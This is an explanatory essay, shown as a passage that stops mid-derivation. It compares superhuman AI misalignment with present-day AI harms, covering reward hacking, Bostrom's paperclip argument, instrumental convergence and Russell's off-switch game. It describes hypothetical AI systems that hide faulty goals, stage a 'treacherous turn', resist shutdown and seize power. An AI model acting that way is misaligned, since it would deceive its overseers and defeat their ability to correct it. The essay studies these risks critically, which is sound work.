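# Superhuman AI Misalignment and Present-Day AI Harms: How the Two Problems Differ

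## What the alignment problem is and what counts as a present-day harm

The alignment problem is how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose goals match the ones people want them to have. Writers disagree about whose wishes count, the designers' or those of people more widely, and about which systems the problem concerns. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about machines far more capable than any human. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also worried about such machines in *Human Compatible* (2019), and gave social media as a present-day example of the same problem. In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the writer Brian Christian treated biased software and dangerous future machines as parts of a single problem.

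Two cases show how widely the word "alignment" is applied. In the first, a court uses a program to estimate how likely each defendant is to commit another crime. Researchers compare the scores with what happened later and find that, among people who did not reoffend, the program had marked members of one group as high-risk more often than members of another. The second case is hypothetical. A very capable system has the task of calculating pi, an example from Russell's lecture slides, and its operators decide to switch it off. If the system chooses among plans by how many digits they yield, and can predict that a shutdown would end the calculation, it will rank plans that prevent the shutdown above plans that allow it.

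People call both systems misaligned, and both produced results that differ from what people wanted, but the cases otherwise have little in common. The risk program produces a number and stops. It does nothing to preserve its error, so a technician who finds the fault can retrain or delete the program, though the court may not have this done. The pi system acts against the people trying to correct it.

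Here, a goal is a state that a system reliably brings about across many situations. The word doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and the goals people meant it to pursue. The pi system clearly has a goal in this sense. It is much less clear whether the risk program has one, and therefore whether "misaligned" is the right word for its mistakes. That depends partly on how such programs come to behave as they do.

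### How a system gets its behaviour

A modern AI system learns most of the rules it follows through training, instead of having programmers write them. Programmers build a model, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. They also supply examples, called training data, and a training objective, which is a formula that scores the model's output. Software then adjusts the numbers in small steps to improve the score.

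For the risk program, the data might be records of past defendants that note whether the police arrested each one again. Let p be the model's prediction, a number between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 for a person who was rearrested and 0 for a person who was not. One simple objective is the average of (p − y)² over all the records, which training reduces. For someone who was not rearrested, a prediction of 0.7 adds 0.49 to the sum, while a prediction of 0.2 adds only 0.04. The formula has no term for how the errors fall across groups, so two models with the same average count as equally good even if one concentrates its false alarms on a single group. The formula also scores predictions against arrests rather than crimes committed.

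A loss is a score that training makes as small as possible. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. For a system learning a video game, the reward might be the points it wins. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, describes most machine learning systems as learning to lower an expected loss or raise an expected reward.

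Chatbots usually go through both kinds of training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrower job. When fine-tuning uses human ratings, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It measures whether raters preferred an answer, not whether the answer is true or useful.

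### Where the objective, the goal and the wish come apart

An objective can fail to capture what its designers wanted. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a system learning to play a video game. If the system finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers cared about. Researchers now call this reward hacking. More capable systems find more glitches, so improving a system's ability can make it worse at playing the game as the programmers intended.

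Real systems do this too, and not only in games. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects designs) to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio, which produced the required signal by amplifying oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the algorithm would not have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant.

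A system can also satisfy its objective perfectly during training and still learn something other than what its designers intended. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable in which the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so it had learned to sort pictures by brightness. The tank story may be a legend, but Taylor and colleagues add a similar one that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects on microscope slides very accurately. The staff had prepared different insects on different days, and the size of the bubbles in the slides changed from day to day, so the classifier could identify the insects by bubble size.

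This failure is harder to catch than the glitch in the game, which the programmers can spot by watching. The tank network scores very well until someone tests it on a photo of a Soviet tank in the rain. Researchers often use "outer alignment" for whether the written objective matches what the programmers want, and "inner alignment" for whether the learned goal matches the written objective.

Even when neither kind of gap is present, people sometimes object to whose wishes a system serves. A company may want its feed to maximise clicks, set that as the objective, and get a system that does so. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", observe that critics call such feeds misaligned with broader social values such as cohesion or truthfulness.

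The biased risk score could have arisen in any of these ways. Its designers may have used arrests as a measure of crime, the model may have picked up a shortcut like the weather in the tank pictures, or the court may have received the system it ordered without ever asking how it treated different groups. The pi system needs only the first kind of fault, a badly chosen objective, along with enough ability to take its operators into account when it plans. That ability would not correct the objective. As Russell wrote in an essay for the online magazine Edge, "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." Taylor and colleagues explain that programmers who discover a faulty objective will want to repair it. A learner that can represent this fact has an incentive to conceal the fault, because a repaired system would be unlikely to achieve the current objective.

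### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

The worry about alignment long predates the term. Jha and colleagues trace it at least to 1951, when Alan Turing spoke of thinking machines that might "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a fuller account in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He reported that a checkers program could learn to beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought a machine could be dangerous without general intelligence if it acted faster than people could follow, because their criticism would then come too late to matter. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production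 six months earlier. If we cannot interfere with such a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, we need to know beforehand that the goal we gave it is "the purpose which we really desire."

Wiener's bottle factory example doesn't require superintelligence, and it could illustrate either of the problems compared here. The next writers on the subject had more capable machines in mind. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines, with the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He called the aim "Friendly AI", which Burden describes as AI that on the whole acts benevolently and benefits humanity.

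Bostrom preferred the term "the control problem". According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his book, he split it into two problems of delegation: the familiar one of getting an employee to carry out a sponsor's wishes, and a new one of getting an AI to carry out its developer's wishes. His remedies for the new problem included limiting what a system can do as well as shaping its goals, so "control" covered more than getting the goals right.

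The term "alignment" came into use in the same year as his book. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a commenter writing on MIRI's behalf reported that the institute's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The commenter recalled that Russell had suggested the word, but when another participant later asked Russell, he said he had not coined it. A second thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, mentions a little-cited 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter. The dates of the drafts are fairly reliable, but the accounts of who first suggested the word rely on memory and conflict.

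MIRI announced the finished agenda on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In it, Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" only for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals." No system in 2014 was smarter than a human in the sense they meant, so none could count as aligned or misaligned.

Jha and colleagues date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. It may be slightly older, since Yudkowsky began an online encyclopedia entry, *AI alignment* (2015), in March 2015, but he revised the entry until 2017 and may have changed its title. He certainly used the phrase in public on 5 May 2016, in his Stanford talk *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016). By then its meaning had begun to change. That year Taylor and colleagues, also at MIRI, asked how to keep behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators", which is a different standard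 from beneficial goals because operators can have bad interests. Russell likewise notes in his slides that a system's goals may match those of "a nefarious subgroup".

Definitions of the problem still varied after the name "alignment" came into use. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related concepts, including Friendly AI and alignment. Russell himself returned to "control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

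The meaning of "alignment" changed most with chatbots. In 2022, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned with human ratings, described models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". MIRI had defined the word for machines smarter than people, but it now applied to products that gave rude or false replies. Jha and colleagues find at least three meanings in use today. Much of the argument over whether bias is "really" an alignment problem comes from people having learned the word from different parts of this history.

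### Which harms are present-day

In this report, present-day harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause. Jha and colleagues survey the complaints, which include predictive policing that reproduces biased associations in its data, facial recognition trained on unrepresentative photographs, feeds that may contribute to addiction or polarisation, and language models that repeat misinformation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had collected up to 31 August 2026. Those records cover harms to people's rights, physical safety and economic assets.

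This definition excludes a failure in a laboratory test that injures nobody, though such a failure can be important evidence about AI systems. It includes harms regardless of their cause, so it covers misuse, in which a person does harm by using an AI system for a bad end. For example, a fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner does present-day harm, even though the tool may be working exactly as its makers intended. Because "present-day" refers to when a harm happens and "misaligned" to something about its cause, an event can be either or both.

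Many writers instead sort the issues by when they expect them to arrive, from near-term to long-term, as Yampolskiy notes. He himself files fairness under narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. Sorting by date made some sense when every system was narrow and superhuman machines were speculative, but it fits badly now. A checkers program could beat its own programmer in Wiener's day, and a program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Today's general-purpose models have uneven abilities. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, describes models that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects. Because there is no single date on which AI becomes superhuman, "near-term" and "long-term" have no fixed reference point.

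The labels also depend on a forecast. Someone who decides that very capable systems will arrive in two years rather than thirty has to move loss of control from one list to the other, although the problem itself hasn't changed. There is also no reason to expect discrimination to stop when more capable systems appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which heise online summarised, avoids this difficulty by sorting risks by source: malicious use, malfunctions, and effects on society as a whole. It places loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

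For the same reason, "superhuman misalignment" here means misalignment in a system capable enough to defeat human attempts to correct it, regardless of when that system exists. Outperforming humans in one field is not enough by itself. A program that can beat any human at Go but do nothing else cannot stop its owner from shutting it down.

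## Bostrom's argument about a superintelligence with the wrong final goal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that misalignment of this kind could end in human extinction. He spread the argument over several chapters, but it comes down to five premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields of thought.
2. Intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
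3. A final goal that captures what people value is hard to install.
4. Most final goals give a capable system reason to survive and to gather resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
5. A superintelligence that did these things against human opposition could prevail.

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve another goal. Saying that a system "has reason" to do something means only that doing it would help achieve the system's goal.

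Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximiser. The owners of a factory give an AI the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. While the AI is weak, it runs the factory well. Once it is superintelligent, it turns the Earth, including the factory's owners, into paperclips. The scenario is an illustration, and Bostrom chose a harmless-sounding goal so that the other parts of the argument have to explain the disaster.

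### Whether people can build one

The first premise sounded speculative in 2014 but much less so now. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject written for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the example of the board game Go. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. They see no reason for progress in more general systems to stop at the human level either.

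The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this way of talking about intelligence is confused. When the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his view that most doom scenarios, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, are "preposterous". He objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

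In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that some later model will be more intelligent than people, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than this. He expects progress to level off eventually, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just below the human level. He also wrote that in 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would get past such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Different abilities also seem to occur together. The models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without training aimed at those skills.

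Alexander makes the stronger case on the first premise, but Pinker's point about experiment still stands. A system that is brilliant at mathematics might still need years of trials to learn how to do something new in the physical world, which affects whether it could prevail.

### Whether great intelligence would bring good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take the repeated "more or less" to mean that he intended the thesis as a guide to what is typically possible, not an infallible principle. They distinguish a strong version, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which each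 pairing is possible in at least one environment.

We can't infer from either version which goals real systems will have. The thesis matters because it means we can't reassure ourselves that any machine clever enough to defeat us would also be wise enough not to want to.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon tried to defend that thought in 2021 by pointing out that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a goal, whatever the goal is. General intelligence is the whole range of human mental abilities, including thinking about ethics. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, but the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence. They argued that a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goal, see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong,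 and drop the goal.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't need a second kind of intelligence. If a paperclip maximiser stops to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs some standard for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will nearly always produce more of them, so it keeps the goal. Häggström therefore counts this reflection as instrumental reasoning too.

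Bostrom allows that the maximiser would change its goal in some cases. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the ecosystem goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal, because doing so would better serve the old one.

Müller and Cannon also ask why a Go-playing superintelligence should be able to think "I cannot win if I am turned off" but not "killing all humans is bad". Häggström answers that it can consider both. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the second thought is false when killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged. If "bad" means "reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the thought may be true, but a machine whose only goal is to win at Go has no reason to act on it.

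This defence would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström is sceptical, but he admits that his reasoning assumes a machine can have a stable final goal of any kind, which is part of the dispute. Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom discussed the possibility that the objectively right act would be to replace us with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

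There is also some evidence from human history. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, cite people who threatened large parts of humanity without the change of heart that Müller and Cannon describe. These people had general intelligence. Another objection, from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, so values are built into it and the paperclip case is unrealistic. That may be true of organisms, but the values are those that helped the organism itself, and in humans they have not prevented the extinction of many other species at our hands.

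In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker objects that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal would be "artificially stupid". It would be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense of the word, so this is partly a disagreement about terms. But Pinker also claims that no technologically sophisticated society would ever build such a system and give it power. That claim depends on whether developers can tell what goal they have installed.

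### Why the right goal is hard to install

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose Mickey writes a scoring rule that gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and the broom looks for actions with a high expected score. The rule doesn't cover the state of the floor, so flooding the room doesn't lower the score. The broom also has a reason to continue after the cauldron looks full. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.999. Another bucket might raise that to 0.9995, in case there is a leak, so the broom keeps fetching water. It floods the room because it follows the rule Mickey wrote, which doesn't match what he wanted.

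Giving the machine a moral instruction doesn't obviously help. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard*, an overview of the subject, gives the example of asking a superintelligence to end all human suffering, which it might do by killing everyone painlessly.

Even a perfect scoring rule would not guarantee inner alignment. Soares's example is evolution. Natural selection favoured brains only for how well they spread their owners' genes, but it produced people who use birth control and who value love, justice and good food for their own sake.

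The broom example comes from a time when researchers imagined writing goals as formulas. People now give language models instructions in plain words, and the models usually understand what the words leave out. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He uses Russell's example of a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was the superintelligence. It refused to give anyone tumours and explained that its aim would be to save lives and avoid needless harm.

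The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without holding it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith alludes to this reply with the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care". A fraudster, for example, can explain why fraud is wrong. Thorstad's question tests whether GPT-4o knows the right answer, and a system could pass even if it would not act on that answer.

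Still, Carlsmith thinks it helps that AI systems understand what people mean. Our ancestors had no concept of spreading their genes, so natural selection could not have made that their direct goal. Language models learn concepts like honesty and harmlessness from human writing before developers start to shape their behaviour, so later training can build on those concepts. This weakens Soares's comparison with evolution. It also makes it unlikely that AI systems, at least ones like today's, will be dangerous because they take instructions too literally. The more serious worry now is that a system will know exactly what people meant and pursue something else.

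The size of the error also matters. Thorstad points out that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that this harm hardly counted. Researchers have examples of systems that learned the wrong goal, such as an agent that collected keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad replies that many of these systems were very simple, and that none of their errors is nearly as large as Bostrom's conclusion requires.

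### Why so many goals would lead to the same behaviour

The instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. The first is that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second, which Bostrom infers from the first, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those instrumental goals. Common examples include survival, acquiring resources, self-improvement and keeping one's final goal unchanged. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. The thesis doesn't cover every final goal, since a system whose goal was to do nothing would have no use for money.

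Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. So the first claim can be true of an agent while the second is false. Bostrom's conclusion requires a claim stronger than either, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

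In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the thesis mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward R in each. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. V*(s) is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect if it starts from state s. They define the power of a state by averaging over many possible reward functions:

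Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition of power subtracts R(s) because power should reflect what the agent can still get, not what it already has. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small example shows where the result comes from. An agent can shut down, which leaves it in a single state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so a patient agent should enter the room under two thirds of the reward functions. If the room had 99 states, the agent should enter it under 99% of reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that options which keep more possibilities open tend to be the best choice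 under most reward functions.

Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. If we believe this result, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If we think a sophisticated agent would treat counting sheep forever as much the same as being switched off, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do. This seems to me a serious problem for using the theorem as a forecast.

 
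It does less damage to the informal argument, which relies on how useful money and staying switched on really are.

Other critics assess each instrumental goal separately. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that some are plausibly convergent and others are not. Thorstad reports that Gallow thinks superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that disempowering people could reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Bales and colleagues caution that Gallow's negative results assume an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, which won't happen in real training. They also cite Salib's argument that an AI has a reason not to improve itself if it can't control the goals of its improved successor.

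Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its final goals. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes would be such an agent if the fifth premise is true.

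### What "turning against humans" means

In this argument, "turning against humans" means that the plan which best serves the system's goal includes harming or disempowering people. The system need not hate anyone. Soares complains that journalists expect AI systems to develop a human hunger for power, or to find their instructions foolish and rebel, but the paperclip maximiser does neither. People matter to its plans only because they might interfere and because they use land, energy and materials that could go into paperclips.

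Indifference is also easier to produce by accident than hatred, because the system's goal only has to leave people out, as Mickey's rule left out the floor. Hatred would require a goal that refers to people and counts their suffering as a success.

An indifferent system might treat people well for a long time, but only while they were useful to its goal or could still stop the system from pursuing it.

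### Whether it could prevail, and whether anyone would see it coming

Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could gain power over people. A system might be far better than humans at persuasion, weapons design or stock trading, for example. Software is easy to copy, so many less impressive systems might also gain power by cooperating. Or people might hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

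Pinker's point about experiment counts mainly against the first route. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange, summarises another of his objections, that machines depend on chips and electricity that people produce and that this dependence is a kind of insurance. In Robbins's summary, Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves. If he is right, the insurance lasts only until people automate the power stations and chip factories, which they might do for ordinary commercial reasons.

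Bostrom thought that testing a system while it is weak, and giving it power only if it behaves well, could fail badly. He called this failure the "treacherous turn". Suppose a system has a bad final goal and understands that its developers will change or delete it if they find out. While it is weak, open defiance would probably fail and good behaviour would get it released, so it behaves well. Once it is strong enough for defiance to succeed, it turns against its developers in pursuit of the same goal.

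Good behaviour in tests might tell us little about whether a system is aligned. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned and hiding it. If it hides perfectly, it passes every test, just as an aligned system would, so the chance after testing is still 20%. But perfect hiding is a strong assumption. If a misaligned system gave itself away in one test out of ten, independently each time, it would have only about a 4% chance of passing thirty tests, and a system that passed them all would have only about a 1% chance of being misaligned. The treacherous turn therefore makes good behaviour worthless as evidence only for systems that know when they are being tested, have goals that extend beyond the test, and hardly ever give themselves away.

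Training could make a system reveal its wrong goal less often without removing the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that punishing a system for seeking power might teach it to do so discreetly, or only when nobody is watching closely, because power often helps to bring about outcomes that earn rewards.

"AI 2027", a 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote, contains a treacherous turn. Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his reply to Alexander in November. A superintelligence waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then kills people with biological weapons, but even here its reason is that they are "too much of an impediment" to its expansion.

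A danger that looks exactly like safety until the last moment is hard to argue about. In their response, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work critics have accused of endangering the world, complained that the safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, has a related complaint. He says people who worry about alignment often treat a model's strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but fail to treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

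### Yudkowsky and Soares's version, and Carlsmith's reply

The strongest current version of the argument is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). This version doesn't require anyone to choose a foolish goal like paperclips. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, training by anything like current methods leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. People would find the world that such an AI most wants worthless. A superintelligence could take over and create that world, so any superintelligence built with these methods will do so.

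MIRI, where both men work, puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Others who accept much of the argument are far less sure. Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and Häggström put the risk over the next century at around 10%. According to Robbins, Pinker replied to Alexander that such numbers are "moods with decimal points". Nobody can calculate them from past cases, but we can still work out how much confidence in each premise they would require. Someone who gave each of Bostrom's five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a probability of about 33%. To get to 90% by this route, they would need to be about 98% sure of each premise.

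Carlsmith suspects that AI motivations will turn out to be strange, and he accepts, for the sake of argument, that pushing slightly wrong values to the extreme would produce a worthless world. But he doesn't think developers need to build an AI whose values would stay good when pushed that far. Yudkowsky calls such a system a "sovereign" AI, meaning one with goals so good that people could safely let it reshape the future without being able to stop it. Carlsmith wants AI that follows instructions safely, which depends mostly on how a system responds when it has a chance to deceive people, escape or take power. If it reliably rejects those options, it can be safe even if its other motives are odd and it doesn't share our hopes for the distant future.

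He compares a safe AI to programs that classify pictures. These programs don't see as people do, and a carefully altered image can fool them when it wouldn't fool a person, but they are still reliable enough for many real uses. Similarly, a safe AI would only have to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every situation anyone could invent.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI that accepts correction is a better target for now than a sovereign, but they expect attempts to build it to fail because avoiding correction would help with so many goals. Carlsmith partly agrees, since a system with a long-range goal might obey the letter of its prohibitions and find the nearest harmful plan they don't cover. He would therefore like to keep long-range goals out of AI systems as far as possible, except those needed to follow instructions safely.

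It is uncertain whether developers can do that. Bales and colleagues cite Carlsmith's earlier argument that systems with goals are very useful for complicated real-world work. Developers may therefore build them on purpose, or training may produce them unintentionally. Bales and colleagues also cite Eric Drexler, who argues that building advanced AI without such goals is possible and preferable. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that strange minds could be safe, but he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down chances at power. If developers do rely on them, he wants that period to be short.

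## Russell's argument about machines certain of the wrong objective

While Bostrom asked what a superintelligence would do with a bad goal, Russell asked in *Human Compatible* why researchers keep designing machines that could have one. He blamed what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that it finds actions likely to achieve it. The machine treats the objective as complete and correct. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Russell about the book on its podcast, points out that neighbouring fields make the same assumption. For example, statisticians minimise a loss and control engineers minimise a cost.

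The approach worked well in laboratories. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on an interview Russell gave that autumn, repeats his example of a robot that can only move around a laboratory. Sending this robot to the lift to meet a visitor is safe because people can foresee most of what it might do. A more capable machine has more ways to reach its objective, and some of them will damage things the objective leaves out. If the objective doesn't mention a vase, a robot that can't lift anything will leave the vase alone, but a stronger one might throw it aside to clear a path.

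Such omissions are hard to avoid even in everyday tasks. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that most people would say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But in San Francisco she has often been stuck behind driverless cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

### King Midas and the gorillas

Russell's "King Midas problem" is that we can't state everything we want. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" once machines are much more intelligent than we are. It is named after gorillas, whose survival now depends on the decisions of a more intelligent species.

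The Midas problem explains why a machine might have a harmful objective, and the gorilla problem explains why people might be unable to correct it once they noticed. The catastrophe Russell fears requires both, because people might be able to correct a harmful objective in a machine they controlled, and a machine they couldn't control might still have good goals. Present-day systems can have the Midas problem alone, and Russell thinks social media feeds already do. A company can still switch off its feed, although 80,000 Hours observes that it may not want to while the feed makes money.

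Russell connects the two problems with a joke that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Like the system calculating pi, a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself from the off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under certain conditions, an agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. This includes agents that expect to do more good by staying on. An agent that did this would still be a long way from disempowering humanity, but people would lose the simplest way to correct a mistake.

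### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes to replace the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of evidence about them is human behavior. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, Russell uses "preference" as economists do, to mean whatever a person would choose from a set of options.

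The third principle comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell began developing in 1998. This method works out what reward would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Russell told Quanta that during a conversation with Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, he saw how the method could help with AI safety. He and his colleagues later studied "assistance games", in which a person and a machine share the person's payoff but only the person knows what it is.

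Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the work of Russell's research centre, CHAI, gives the example of a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stop. Under the standard model the robot treats her as an obstacle, but in an assistance game it takes her screaming as evidence that she doesn't want the children to go, so it stays at home.

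In the interview InternetUA reported, Russell said he regrets using the term "value alignment". He thinks it makes people believe the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. His principles are meant to make a machine safe while its knowledge of our preferences is incomplete.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, turned the proposal into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

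Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If she always makes the right choice, the three options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best for the robot because the human knows whether the action is harmful and stops it only if it is. The robot's payoff is the same as hers, so it is better off switched off in exactly the cases where she would switch it off.

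Let U be the value of the action, and let E stand for an average over the robot's beliefs. When the human is perfectly rational, the robot gains this much by deferring instead of taking its next best option:

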